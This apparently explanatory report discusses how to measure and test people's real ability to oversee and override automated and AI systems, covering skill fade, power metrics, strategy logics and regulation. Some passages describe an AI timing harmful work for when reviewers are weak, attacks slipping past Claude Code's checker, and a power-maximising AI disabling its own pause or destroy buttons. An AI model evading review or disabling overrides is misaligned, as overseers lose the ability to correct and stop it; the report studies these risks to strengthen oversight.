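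Average availability also doesn't show whether failures are scattered or come in long runs. In Gan and Gan's illustration, the medium checker is unavailable a fifth of the time. If each period's failure is independent of the last, the first unit of expertise is worth 2.46 units of prevented harm. If failures tend to persist, it is worth 1.98 units while the checker is working and 4.38 once it has failed. Long periods of good service therefore weaken the case for keeping skills that will be far more valuable during a long interruption.

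Averages are least reliable when the machine's aims may differ from the operator's. Unlike an ordinary fault, an AI system trying to get harmful work past its reviewers could time its attempt for when review was weak. In Gan and Gan's illustration, the best time would be just after the strong checker failed, following a long period in which it had worked well. Their model does not include such an adversary, but they note that a minimum standard would still hold at that moment, at least for the kinds of error it covers. An adversary could choose other kinds of error or make many attempts.

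Even a good check can fail when attempts are repeated. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built synthetic attacks to get past Claude Code's automated check, which still missed 7 per cent of them after Anthropic strengthened it. If ten such attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52 per cent. But Anthropic says the attacks were more malicious than anything its model would do unprompted, and in practice one detected attempt might lead a user to shut the agent down. To catch 99 per cent of attempts while the checker was down, human reviewers in Gan and Gan's illustration would need more than six times the expertise that the medium-checker organisation keeps.

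Some AI safety plans assume this problem doesn't arise. Gan and Gan describe control protocols in which a weaker, trusted model flags suspicious work for people to audit. These protocols assume that an audit always reveals an attack. If the auditors lose skill, such a protocol becomes less safe even though its monitor and audit budget stay the same.

### Two figures instead of one

Control through a machine is the operator's own to the extent that the result follows the operator's choice, whatever that choice is, and that the operator could correct the result if it stopped following that choice. An overall success rate cannot measure both, so an assessment should report separately what the operator can achieve when the machine carries out the operator's choices and when it does not.

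The second figure should include any help that would be available in time, such as a second checker or an expert on call, as well as unaided human skill. Anyone giving this figure should also specify how the machine stops doing what the operator wants. Gan and Gan's 21.5 per cent applies to staff who know that their checker has failed. Staff who still trusted a checker that had silently stopped working might catch fewer errors, because they would have no reason to look.

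## Measures that build in human limits

POWER and empowerment describe what an operator could do by always pressing the right button, but a measure of exercisable control also has to account for operators who sometimes press the wrong one. Heitzig and Potham (2025) proposed such a measure in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* and revised it in August 2026 in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They intended it as an objective for AI systems, which would try to increase people's power without knowing or guessing what anyone wants. An analyst can also use it to score the power of a person at a console.

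### The chance of reaching a goal

The measure starts with a single goal, such as a tank at 60 degrees or a plant safely shut down. Goal-attainment capability, C, is the probability that a person reaches the goal, discounted for delay, when they behave as real people do. An analyst works it out one step at a time:

- If the goal already holds, C = 1.
- If the process has ended without reaching the goal, C = 0.
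- Otherwise, C = γ × the average value of C at the next step.

As in POWER, γ is the discount factor, here slightly below 1. The average accounts for chance, the machine's actions and the person's actions when pursuing that goal. Suppose an operator has a 90 per cent chance of shutting the plant down in exactly three steps and no chance after that. With γ at 0.99, C is 0.9 × 0.99³, or about 0.87.

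Heitzig and Potham derive part of this rule from axioms. These require, among other things, that C depend only on the probabilities of what happens, equal zero exactly when the goal is out of reach, and be determined by its possible values one step later. Many formulas meet these conditions, including some that distort the probabilities before averaging them. Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest formula and called the choice pragmatic.

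### Adding up the goals

A person's individual power, I, combines C for every goal the person might have. The 2026 paper sets out seven axioms for it:

1. Neutrality: only the values of C matter, not which goals they belong to.
2. Monotonicity: raising C for any goal raises I, without sudden jumps.
3. Independence: a goal that is equally attainable in two situations does not affect which of them ranks higher.
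4. Unreachable goals: adding a goal that the person cannot reach changes nothing.
5. Reliability preference: shifting some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises I.
6. Delay invariance: multiplying every C by the same factor does not change which of two situations ranks higher.
7. Additivity: if two consoles do not affect each other, a person's power over both together is the sum of their power over each.

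The first four axioms mean that I must come from transforming each C, adding up the results and rescaling the total. The fifth makes the transformation curve upwards, so that going from 0.8 to 0.9 adds more than going from 0.1 to 0.2. Delay invariance then leaves only a power, C^ζ, with ζ (zeta) greater than 1, because a factor common to every C can then be taken outside the sum. Additivity requires a logarithm. Someone with four results on one console and two on another has eight combinations, and logarithms turn that multiplication into 2 + 1 = 3 bits. The result is

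I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals. A person who can reach any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits. Empowerment gives the same figure when chance plays no part, since it is then the logarithm of the number of reachable states, as *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) sets out.

The value of ζ determines how much reliability matters. Suppose one operator can choose either of two results for certain, while a second can choose between two coin tosses, each of which leads to one of two further results. The second operator has four possible results but can reach each only half the time. If ζ were 1, both operators would have 1 bit. With ζ at 2, the second operator's sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, which gives a score of 0 bits.

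Heitzig and Potham prefer ζ = 2 because it makes the scores symmetric. A person who can choose any of k results scores log₂ k, and a person who gets one of the k results at random, whatever they do, scores −log₂ k.

The reliability axiom is debatable for emergencies. With ζ at 2, an operator who can hold the temperature 95 per cent of the time and shut the plant down 55 per cent of the time scores higher than one who can do each 75 per cent of the time. Most plant managers would probably prefer the second operator.

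During the bad batch, automation lowers the chance of saving the tank from 0.90 to 0.36. If the goals are the two possible outcomes, a saved tank and an overheated one, and the operator could certainly let the tank overheat, then the measure I, without the discount, falls from log₂(0.90² + 1), or 0.86 bits, to 0.18 bits. Option counting, POWER and empowerment did not fall at all.

On an ordinary shift, however, the value of I can rise. In the earlier example, three manual settings dropped from 0.95 to 0.60 through lack of practice while the company added four automatic settings at 0.99. Together, these changes raise I from 1.44 to 2.32 bits. Because the measure is neutral between goals, trivial goals can also outweigh important ones. If the new console let the operator choose reliably among 16 screen colours, and the analyst counted each colour as a goal, the score during the bad batch would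 be 4.1 bits. An analyst therefore has to score the emergency separately and choose the goals carefully.

### Scoring the hidden mode

Heitzig and Potham proved that I is at least as high as empowerment for a perfectly rational person who makes a single choice, if each possible result counts as a goal and ζ is 1. For example, two buttons that misfire 10 per cent of the time give 0.53 bits of empowerment and an I of log₂ 1.8, or 0.85 bits.

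The link no longer holds when people make mistakes. If the buttons work perfectly but the operator's hand slips one time in ten, empowerment is one bit and I is still 0.85.

The device with a hidden mode shows a larger difference. Its two buttons swap effects when the mode is on, and a coin toss sets the mode before each press. This example assumes that "up" and "down" are the only goals, ζ is 2, and there is no discount. If the operator can see the mode, C is 1 for both goals and I is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If the operator can't see it, C is 1/2 for both goals, the sum is 2 × 1/4, and I is log₂ 1/2, or −1 bit. Logging the mode after each press raised empowerment to a full bit, but it leaves I at −1 bit.

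The negative score depends on the choice of goals. The 2026 paper requires the goals to cover every state, including the present one, so at least one goal always has a C of 1 and the score, I, cannot fall below zero. Adding "where the device is now" as a third goal gives scores of 1.58 bits with the mode visible and 0.58 bits with it hidden, so the loss is still exactly 1 bit.

The 2025 paper describes a similar case, in which an AI can do task A or task B and offers a person two buttons. If the AI labels the buttons and commits to the labels, a perfectly rational person has 1 bit. If it leaves them unlabelled, the person can only guess and has −1 bit, even if the AI has a firm plan for each button. If the AI does task A without asking, the person has 0 bits, because A is certain and B is impossible.

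An AI maximising this score would therefore label its buttons, as a designer would want. But it would do so only for people who press the right button more than about 71 per cent of the time, because 2C² has to exceed 1. For anyone less reliable, it would score higher by doing task A and offering no choice. This is because the score favours reliability, and people who value having a say could reasonably object.

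### When more options leave less power

To calculate C, an analyst needs a model of how people choose. Heitzig and Potham mostly use a standard one in which people favour better options but sometimes pick worse ones. A parameter β (beta) controls how strongly people favour the better options. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option.

Suppose a menu has k options, each leading to a different result, and the person wants one of them. The right option gets a weight of e^β and each of the k − 1 wrong ones a weight of 1. Without the discount, the chance of picking the right option is

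C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

and adding up k such goals gives

I = log₂ k + ζ × log₂ [e^β / (e^β + k − 1)]

Each extra option raises the first term and lowers the second. They balance when 1/k = ζ / (e^β + k − 1), which gives

k ≈ (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about 19 options.

| Options on the menu | Bits by counting (log₂ k) | Chance of getting the chosen result | Usable power, I (bits) |
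|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 83% | 1.8 |
| 19 | 4.2 | 53% | 2.4 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 17% | 1.5 |

The menu of 100 leaves the person with less usable power than the menu of five. This measure is therefore not monotone.

When β is large, the success rate at the best menu size is close to (ζ − 1)/ζ, whatever the person's skill. With ζ = 2, more skilled people get longer menus but still fail about half the time, and few designers would call such a menu ideal. Raising ζ to 5 would cut the best menu for β = 3 to about five options, with 83 per cent success.

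The result also depends on the layout. Suppose a designer sorts the 100 options into ten groups of ten, and the person picks a group and then an option. With β still at 3 for each choice, the chance of success rises from 17 to 48 per cent and I rises from 1.5 to 4.5 bits. The formula gives a limit for a flat list of equally tempting options, not for the number of things a machine should be able to do.

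On the tank's console, lost skill can outweigh extra options. If each of the three original settings counts as a separate result and β is 3, the operator has 1.31 bits. With seven settings and the same β, the operator would have 2.05 bits. If years of automation lowered β to 2, the operator would have only 1.09 bits with seven settings, less than with the original three.

Heitzig and Potham also calculate how many times an AI should ask for confirmation. In their example, a person gives the wrong order, or the wrong answer to a confirmation request, 10 per cent of the time, and γ is 0.99. Asking once raises C from 0.89 to 0.96, and asking again lowers it slightly because of the delay. The 2025 version recommended asking twice because its formula left out the delay in the round that succeeds.

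This calculation treats each answer as an independent chance to catch a mistake. But Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts grew. If the same inattention or misunderstanding affects both answers, a second question adds delay but little protection.

### Where each gap enters the model

The formula for I contains nothing about deadlines, practice or displays. An analyst has to put them into the model from which C comes.

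| Gap | Where it belongs in the model |
|---|---|
| Time | A lower β when time is short, and a deadline after which the goal is out of reach |
| Skill | A β that depends on recent practice |
| Visibility | The person's beliefs, which depend only on what they have observed |
| Latency | The rules for how the plant or machine changes after a command |

Heitzig and Potham allow β to vary with the situation, so it can fall under time pressure. In the earlier response-time example, an alert operator had about an 88 per cent chance of acting within 20 seconds and 50 per cent within 10. If the only options are acting and doing nothing, those chances correspond to β values of about 2 and 0. But a β of 0 also implies that an operator who wanted to leave the plant alone would intervene half the time, which is absurd. So β has to depend on the goal as well, as the 2025 paper allows. That paper also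 assumes that people sometimes act out of habit, regardless of what would work best, and habit may take over when there is no time to think.

Neither paper models the loss of skill through automation, so neither counts the control an operator later loses from lack of practice. To include it, an analyst could make recent practice part of the state of the world, so that each period of automatic running lowers β for the periods that follow. If β started at 3 and fell by 10 per cent in each period without practice, it would be just under 2 after four periods, and the best flat menu would shrink from 19 options to six. An AI that planned far enough ahead would then have a reason to leave people some of the work.

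The main equations in both papers let a person's behaviour depend on the true state of the world, including machine state that the person cannot see. An analyst who applied them directly to the device with the hidden mode could give the simulated operator knowledge that the real one lacks, and score the device at 1 bit instead of −1. A supplement to the 2025 paper provides a version in which people act on their memory of what they have observed, so an operator who has seen the same things in two different modes must behave the same way in both.

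Latency should be modeled in the plant's dynamics because discounting barely accounts for it. With γ at 0.99 and ζ at 2, delaying every result by seven steps lowers the measure by only 0.2 bits. If the tank overheats after six steps, the same delay leaves no chance of saving it.

### Planning for a machine that fails

An AI that expected never to fail could raise people's scores by doing everything for them. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI plan as if, at every step, it had a small chance of breaking down and doing nothing. It could also assume a small chance of becoming corrupted and trying to reduce people's power. Policies that leave people helpless without the AI would then score worse.

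How much worse depends on how the AI combines good and bad periods. For one person, with the remaining parameters set to 1, the AI tries to keep the average of 2^−I low across time and possible futures. Since 2^−I is 0.125 when I is 3 bits and 1 when I is 0 bits, a period of helplessness raises the average sharply.

Suppose, with invented figures, that full automation gives an operator 3 bits while the machine works and none when it fails. Keeping the operator in practice gives 2.9 bits while the machine works and 2 when it fails. An AI that assumed the machine would never fail would choose full automation. If it assumed the machine would be out of action more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, it would keep the operator in practice. With a simple average of the bits, that threshold would be 4.8 per cent.

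This is a promising way to discourage dependence, because it forces the planner to consider what people can do with and without the machine. But somebody has to choose the failure rate, and in this example an AI told to assume 1 per cent would let the operator's skills lapse. Neither paper tests the idea.

### Empowerment with a limited repertoire

Another approach keeps empowerment but restricts the actions it counts, originally to reduce computation. With four actions per step, an agent has more than a million possible sequences of ten steps. *Empowerment – an Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes "impoverished empowerment", a method Anthony and colleagues proposed in 2011. It examines short sequences, keeps the few that contribute most to empowerment, and builds longer sequences from the points where those end. Anthony and colleagues argued that this was closer to what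 a mind could plausibly do. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) calls the retained sequences "meta-actions", which resemble a person's practised routines.

The method chooses the sequences that add most to the score, so unlike practised routines, they may be unfamiliar to the operator. To assess a real operator, an analyst would have to fill the repertoire with procedures that the operator can perform.

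*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines "feasible empowerment", which counts only the action sequences an agent can complete within its starting budget. If the budget were seconds, the measure would exclude any procedure that took longer than the time available. The measure could therefore fall when an emergency left less time.

Restricting the repertoire still does not show which results a person has lost. If the tank operator forgot all three manual settings but learned four automatic ones, empowerment over the practised actions would rise from 1.58 bits to 2. The repertoire also either includes a procedure or excludes it, so an operator who succeeds 36 per cent of the time counts as fully able or not able at all. Recording the hidden mode after each press would still raise the score.

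### Strategies simple enough to follow

Logicians have approached the problem by asking how complicated a successful plan has to be. In alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), a researcher can write a formula stating that a customer can guarantee getting a ticket from a machine, whatever anyone else does. The formula is true if at least one successful strategy exists. In *Natural Strategic Ability*, Jamroga, Malvone and Murano object that it would be true even if the simplest successful strategy had millions of clauses, more than any customer could work out, remember or follow.

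Their version, NatATL, adds a limit on complexity, as in the claim that the customer can get a ticket using a strategy of complexity at most 10. A strategy is an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action, and the person follows the first rule whose condition holds. Its complexity is the total number of symbols in the conditions. The limit can also be used to show that people are unable to do something. Jamroga and colleagues suggest that most voters could not sell their vote if doing so required a strategy of complexity above 50.

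People also need to know when a condition holds. *Natural Strategic Ability under Imperfect Information* (Jamroga, Malvone and Murano, 2019) therefore allows only conditions about what the agent knows, so an agent has to act the same way in any two situations it cannot tell apart. In the paper's example, two robots catch parts from two conveyor belts, and a part breaks if it arrives at a belt with no robot. Both robots start at the same belt. The first can tell only which belt it is at, and the second can tell only whether they are at the same belt. They can prevent all damage if the first robot never moves and the second moves whenever they are together. This plan has complexity 5, and no plan of complexity 4 works.

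The same method can analyse the tank. If the console shows the mode, the operator needs three rules: when the tank is hot and in automatic mode, switch to manual; when it is hot, open the valve fully; otherwise do nothing. The complexity, measured by counting the symbols for "knows", is 7. If the console hides the mode, rules based only on the present moment are not enough, because they would have the operator do the same thing in both modes. No single action works in both, since turning the handle does nothing in automatic and selecting manual does not open the valve. A strategy that uses memory still works: select manual, then turn the handle. The designer can therefore see that without the display, the operator must remember having selected manual.

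The definition of ability matters here. Suppose Maisy does not know the combination of her safe. Dialing the right numbers is still a very short strategy for opening it, so she can open the safe under the objective definition, which Jamroga and colleagues use for their main results. They also discuss a subjective definition, which requires a strategy to work in every situation that the agent cannot distinguish from the real one. Maisy's strategy fails that test because she doesn't know which numbers are right. Operators need the subjective definition, because a plan that happens to suit the hidden mode is of little use to someone who cannot tell that it does.

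Before anyone builds the console or trains a crew, designers can use these logics to identify emergencies for which no short procedure exists. *A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability* (2024) presents software that automates such checks. But basic NatATL tests only whether an agent can guarantee an outcome, so one unavoidable failure in a thousand counts as inability. *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) extends the approach to systems that involve chance. Length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because a crew may perform a long, familiar checklist better than a three-rule procedure they have never practised. The logic also doesn't show whether an operator would remember even the short procedure under pressure.

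### The AI's picture of people

Heitzig and Potham's measure can reflect how well people perform only if its model of them is accurate. When an AI uses the measure as its objective, the AI's own model of people determines its score. The 2026 paper warns that training errors could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, leading to "wishful thinking", especially about human behaviour.

Suppose an AI believes a person's β is 3 when it is really 2. It offers 19 options in a flat list and calculates that the person has 2.4 bits, when the true figure is 0.7. A menu of six options would have given the person 1.1 bits. Overestimating people's abilities therefore raises the AI's score and makes its help worse.

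The parameters are also value choices. The axioms require ζ to be above 1 but do not set its exact value, and γ determines how much a delay matters. The list of goals may matter most, as the screen colours showed. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that splitting some goals into more variations than others can distort the result. They suggest making every state a goal, or weighting goals by how likely people are to have them. But weighting by likelihood can give too little weight to important goals that operators rarely have, such as an emergency shutdown.

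Maximising the measure may also lead an AI to disable overrides. Heitzig and Potham analysed an AI that could disable its own pause and destroy buttons. It would usually disable the destroy button, because destroying the AI would permanently end its help. It would usually leave the pause button working, but not if people lost too much power while it was paused or were too likely to press it. In one simulation, a person had 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without. In that case, the AI would disable the pause button if it expected people to press it at more than about one in eleven opportunities.

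The AI might also mislead people about each other's intentions if that made their goals easier to reach. Assuming that the AI might become hostile could change what it does with the buttons, but neither paper works out the effect. These dangers come from giving an AI the score as a target. An outside analyst could avoid them by calculating I only to measure how much control an operator has.

### Helping one person at another's expense

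A measure of one person's power does not show what happens to everyone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied this with simulated people in small grid worlds. An AI assistant learned to help a user while a bystander pursued their own goals nearby. The researchers measured how much the bystander's actions influenced later states, and compared this with the bystander's influence when the assistant acted at random.

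The experiment used 400 generated layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. In each layout, one assistant was trained to increase the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often the bystander lost influence.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
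| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stayed on the bystander's goal. Others left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them did not help the user. An assistant that could freeze the bystander often did so when the user was close by. More capable assistants did not always do more harm. For the two that could move any box, the training objective made a large difference.

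The simulated people followed fixed rules, so they could not adapt or complain, and the grids were only five-by-five. The results show that this kind of harm arises easily without anyone intending it, but the percentages do not predict how often real assistants would cause it.

Yang and colleagues also tested an assistant that aimed to increase both the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where helping only the user had disempowered the bystander, this joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. With many bystanders, an assistant would also need to know what each of them could do.

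Heitzig and Potham's full objective covers everyone affected and gives extra weight to those with the least power. It combines individual scores as

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over people and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the formula protects the least powerful. With ξ at 1, two people with 2 bits each give a P of 1. If one had 5 bits and the other none, P would be slightly below zero, even though the total number of bits had risen.

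At ξ = 1, no gain for one other person can make up for reducing someone from 1 bit to 0, but P would still go up if two other people each rose from 1 bit to more than 2. A higher ξ would prevent that trade, so setting ξ is another value choice.

### Evidence so far

The 2025 paper includes one small simulation, in which a robot shared a grid with a simulated human who could not open a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way without knowing where the human wanted to go. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour in a simple setting, but the simulated human followed the same kind of model that the robot used to predict it.

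The 2026 paper contains proofs and toy cases, and leaves large-scale estimation and empirical validation to a companion paper. Heitzig and Potham call for tests with real people in safety-critical settings and for independent red-teaming, in which outsiders try to make the approach fail. The β of 3 in the menu example does not come from a real operator, and finding realistic values will require trials with people at real or simulated controls.

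## Testing what operators can actually do

A list of permissions shows which overrides exist, but only trials can show how often they work. To estimate exercisable control, a tester chooses an emergency, an outcome and a time limit, repeatedly puts operators in that situation, and counts how often they achieve the outcome in time. If the tank's operators save 18 of 50 simulated bad batches, the estimate is 0.36. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.50, which still rules out 0.85.

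The trials should include cases in which the right choice is to leave the automation alone. An operator who opened the valve whenever the temperature reading changed slightly would ruin many good batches while saving all the bad ones. The success rate for each outcome is an estimate of goal-attainment capability, apart from the discount for delay, so trials could also supply the realistic figures that Heitzig and Potham's measure needs.

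### Four tests

A tester can plant known faults among sound work and record how many the operator catches, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. These seeded faults yield a detection rate and, if the tester also counts how often operators reject sound work, a false alarm rate. The measure d′ combines the two:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Suppose one reviewer catches 80 per cent of planted faults but rejects 40 per cent of sound work, while another catches 60 per cent and rejects 5 per cent. The first scores 1.1 and the second 1.9, so the second is much better at telling faulty work from sound work, even though the first catches more faults.

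In an unannounced takeover test, usually run in a simulator, the automation fails or hands over control when the operator does not expect it. The tester measures the time until the process is stable, because a quick first response may be a bad one. The tester also records the quality of the response, such as how far a pilot strays from the flight path. Operators who never respond must stay in the results as failures, because leaving them out would make the average response time look too short. Some trials should have no alert, since real failures often happen without one.

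Having operators work with the automation switched off shows how much skill they still have. Casner and colleagues tested pilots this way but had no earlier results for comparison. An employer can get a baseline by testing staff before it introduces automation, then repeat the test at intervals. Because the operators know the automation is off, the test cannot show whether they would notice a silent failure.

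To test a stop command, the tester measures how long the machine takes to stop completely and how much damage it does in the meantime. The slowest stops matter more than the average because they leave the most time for damage. The tester should use a copy of the system with dummy data, try the command while the machine is busy, and send it from wherever the operator is likely to be. Summer Yue could stop her agent from her computer but not from her phone. The test should also run long enough to show whether the machine starts again, as MCAS did five seconds after pilots stopped trimming.

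A stop command that worked last month may not work after an update. Zhu and Cai treat an agent as a combination of a model, the software around it, its environment and whoever delegates work to it. A change to any of these may require a new test.

### Gan and Gan's measurement protocol

Gan and Gan propose a protocol that combines seeded faults with unaided work to test whether staff could still catch errors if an automated checker failed. They have not yet tried it in an organisation.

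The organisation first specifies which errors staff must catch and what information they would still have without the checker. It then tests staff on new cases for which independent experts have established the right answer. The cases should resemble those staff would face if the checker failed. For example, if the checker is likely to fail because the work has changed, familiar cases would make the test too easy.

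The table shows results from Gan and Gan's illustration, in which everyone wrongly rejects 5 per cent of sound work. Squaring d′ is useful because, in their model, the squared values for independent sources of evidence can be added together.

| Who checks the work | Errors caught | d′ | d′² |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without special training | 12.6% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Staff without the checker | 50.0% | 1.65 | 2.71 |
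| Checker alone | 80.4% | 2.50 | 6.25 |
| Staff with the checker | 91.1% | 2.99 | 8.96 |

Staff expertise is the difference between the first two rows, or 2.46. The checker adds 6.25 to what the staff achieve, the same as its score alone, so the staff are making full use of it. If it added less, the staff might be deferring to it instead of using their own judgement, or both might be relying on the same evidence. Some of the shortfall could also be because the checker reports only a pass or a fail. Testing the checker again on current work can reveal a silent failure, because its own score will have dropped.

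To catch 90 per cent of errors without the checker, the staff would need a d′ of about 2.93. The square of that is 8.56, which requires expertise of 8.31, more than three times what they have.

A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases would measure d′² with a standard error of about 0.8. It could easily distinguish a d′² of 2.71 from one of 8.56, but could not detect the 0.37 that these staff would lose in one period without practice. Increasing the number of sound cases to 400 would reduce the standard error of d′ from 0.25 to 0.16, because false alarms are rare and a small sample contains only a few.

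An organisation can measure how quickly expertise fades by testing staff repeatedly and recording how much they practise and train. Random errors in the scores make skills appear to fade faster than they do, so Gan and Gan suggest dividing each test into two halves and using one to correct for errors in the other. The organisation also needs to know how long new training takes to help, which it can estimate from how long trainees take to become competent. If staff lose 15 per cent of their expertise each period and training takes four periods to help, they need an expertise level of 8.31 / 0.85³, or about 13.5, when the checker fails.

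The protocol measures whether people find errors but not how quickly. A reviewer who found every error a day too late would get an excellent score, so Gan and Gan say that testers must add a time limit when speed matters.

### Twelve overrides

Suppose a plant lists 12 overrides for its automated system. Testers stage the situation each override is meant for and record how often operators use it successfully within the time allowed.

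| Type of override | Number | Chance that each succeeds in time | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a setting | 5 | 0.98 | 4.9 |
| Pause or redirect the machine | 4 | 0.90 | 3.6 |
| Run part of the process by hand | 2 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Shut down in an emergency | 1 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| Total | 12 | | 9.7 |

Operators have 12 overrides, and if they needed each one once, an average of 9.7 would succeed. A manager who saw only those two figures would probably be satisfied, but the least reliable override, emergency shutdown, has a success rate of only 0.20.

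Adding reliable settings could raise both of those figures even while emergency shutdown became less reliable. Only the worst case would reveal the loss.

The worst-case result depends partly on luck. If all 12 overrides really succeeded 90 per cent of the time and testers tried each 20 times, there would be an 82 per cent chance that at least one scored 80 per cent or less. Testers should therefore retest the lowest-scoring override before concluding that it is weak.

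### Why multiplying separate scores misleads

Multiplying separate scores for time, skill, visibility and latency is not valid, because separate tests do not measure the chance of completing each step in a particular emergency after the earlier steps have succeeded. The figures in the tank table were chances of this kind, so they could be multiplied.

Suppose the time budget is ten minutes. Operators always take six minutes to diagnose the fault and act, and the override then takes five minutes to work. Each time is within the budget, so both tests give a score of 1, and the product of the scores is also 1. But the whole response takes eleven minutes, so it always fails.

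A single emergency can also worsen all four gaps at once, as one false sensor reading caused several problems on the 737 MAX. Suppose an operator has a 0.95 chance of overcoming each gap in nine emergencies out of ten, but only a 0.5 chance in the tenth. The average for each gap is 0.905, and multiplying the four averages gives 0.67.

The operator's real success rate is 0.95⁴, or 0.81, in the nine milder emergencies and 0.5⁴, or 0.06, in the severe one, for an average of 0.74. The product of the four steps' average success rates is a little too low as an overall average, because the failures occur together, and more than ten times too high for the severe emergency. Testers can avoid both errors by staging the whole emergency and recording whether the operator gets the intended result. Testing the steps separately still helps testers find out why an operator failed.

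### The overseer and the override

When an operator fails a trial, the employer needs to know whether to train the operator or redesign the machine. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, provide a framework for human oversight of AI that helps to separate these cases. They identify two conditions for a successful intervention:

- Oversight capability is whether the person is able to act. It includes authority, skill, willingness, an understanding of the situation and coordination with other overseers.
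- Intervention feasibility is whether the action is available and workable in the circumstances. It depends on how much effort, money and risk the action involves, how urgent it is and how often the overseer has to take it.

Overseers also have to know when to intervene. Gaube and colleagues divide this into having the right information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. Most of Anthropic's testers failed to notice or recognise the danger, so training might have helped them. Yue knew what was wrong but needed a better override.

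The two conditions overlap, because a procedure that takes a beginner great effort may be easy for someone who has practised it. A tester can help separate them by asking an expert who already knows what is wrong to try the same override. If the expert also cannot complete it in time, more training is unlikely to be enough.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two people shared responsibility for oversight and each might leave a problem to the other. The template is good for finding such gaps in a plan, but it does not measure how often an override succeeds.

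People may exercise much of their control over AI agents before the work starts. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that reviewing every action defeats the purpose of using an agent, while reviewing overall patterns may reveal harm too late. They propose that users also set rules in advance, including when the agent must hand a decision back, and revise the rules after inspecting its work. Their argument is philosophical, but a tester could check a handover rule by planting a case that should trigger it, then recording whether the agent hands over the decision and whether the user decides well.

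### What the rules require

US regulations for nuclear reactor operators specify both practice and tests, while the EU's AI Act specifies neither for the people who oversee AI. The table compares both sets of rules with the US rule for airline pilots.

| Who | Minimum recent practice | Regular tests | After too little practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| US power reactor operators | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter | Annual operating test and a periodic written exam | 40 hours of supervised work |
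| US airline pilots | Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days | Separate checks under other rules | Three supervised takeoffs and landings |
| Overseers of high-risk AI in the EU | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

The reactor operators' minimum shifts, set by eCFR's *§ 55.53 Conditions of licenses* (2026) in the online edition of US federal regulations, guarantee less practice than they may appear to. eCFR's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* (2026) defines operators as active if they hold a required position on the shift crew and carry out its duties, so an uneventful quarter of monitoring counts.

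Other requirements in Part 55 do more to maintain emergency skills. In the standard training programme, operators practise some events every year, including loss of coolant and loss of electrical power, and others every two years, including the failure of an automatic control system. They can do much of this practice on a simulator. A plant may use a different programme if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves it.

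These rules may change. In September 2026, the NRC proposed more flexibility in licensing control-room staff as part of a wider overhaul of reactor regulation (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

The airline rule, eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* (2026), also allows pilots to use a simulator. Pilots who have not flown enough must perform a takeoff with a simulated engine failure to requalify. But the rule does not require pilots to make their three routine landings by hand. Nor does it require captains to have been the "sole manipulator of the flight controls", as eCFR's *§ 135.247 Pilot qualifications* (2026) does for smaller commercial operators.

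A pilot who lands more often than the rule requires may still become inaccurate. The long-haul captains Haslbeck studied landed, on average, more than three times as often as required, yet some of the long-haul captains in a related test exceeded the licensing limits.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by intervening or stopping the system. Article 26 requires the organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. As Gan and Gan point out, the Act does not specify how overseers should stay competent when AI does the routine work. Nor does it specify how anyone should verify that they could cope if part of the system became unavailable.

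The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Gan and Gan suggest that organisations adapt three parts of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and supervised work for reviewers who fall below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the share of errors that staff need to catch. This is more sensible than copying the reactor operators' hours, since the same amount of practice may be plenty for one system the Act covers and far too little for another.

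### Expected drills, rare events and gamed scores

Operators who expect a drill may be more alert than usual. Testers can vary the timing, but planted faults are still likely to be much more common than real ones. If one test case in 20 contains a fault and one real case in 1,000 does, operators encounter faults 50 times as often in the test. At the real rate, a test would need 100,000 cases to include 100 faults. Frequent drills may also teach operators to assume that a real emergency is another drill.

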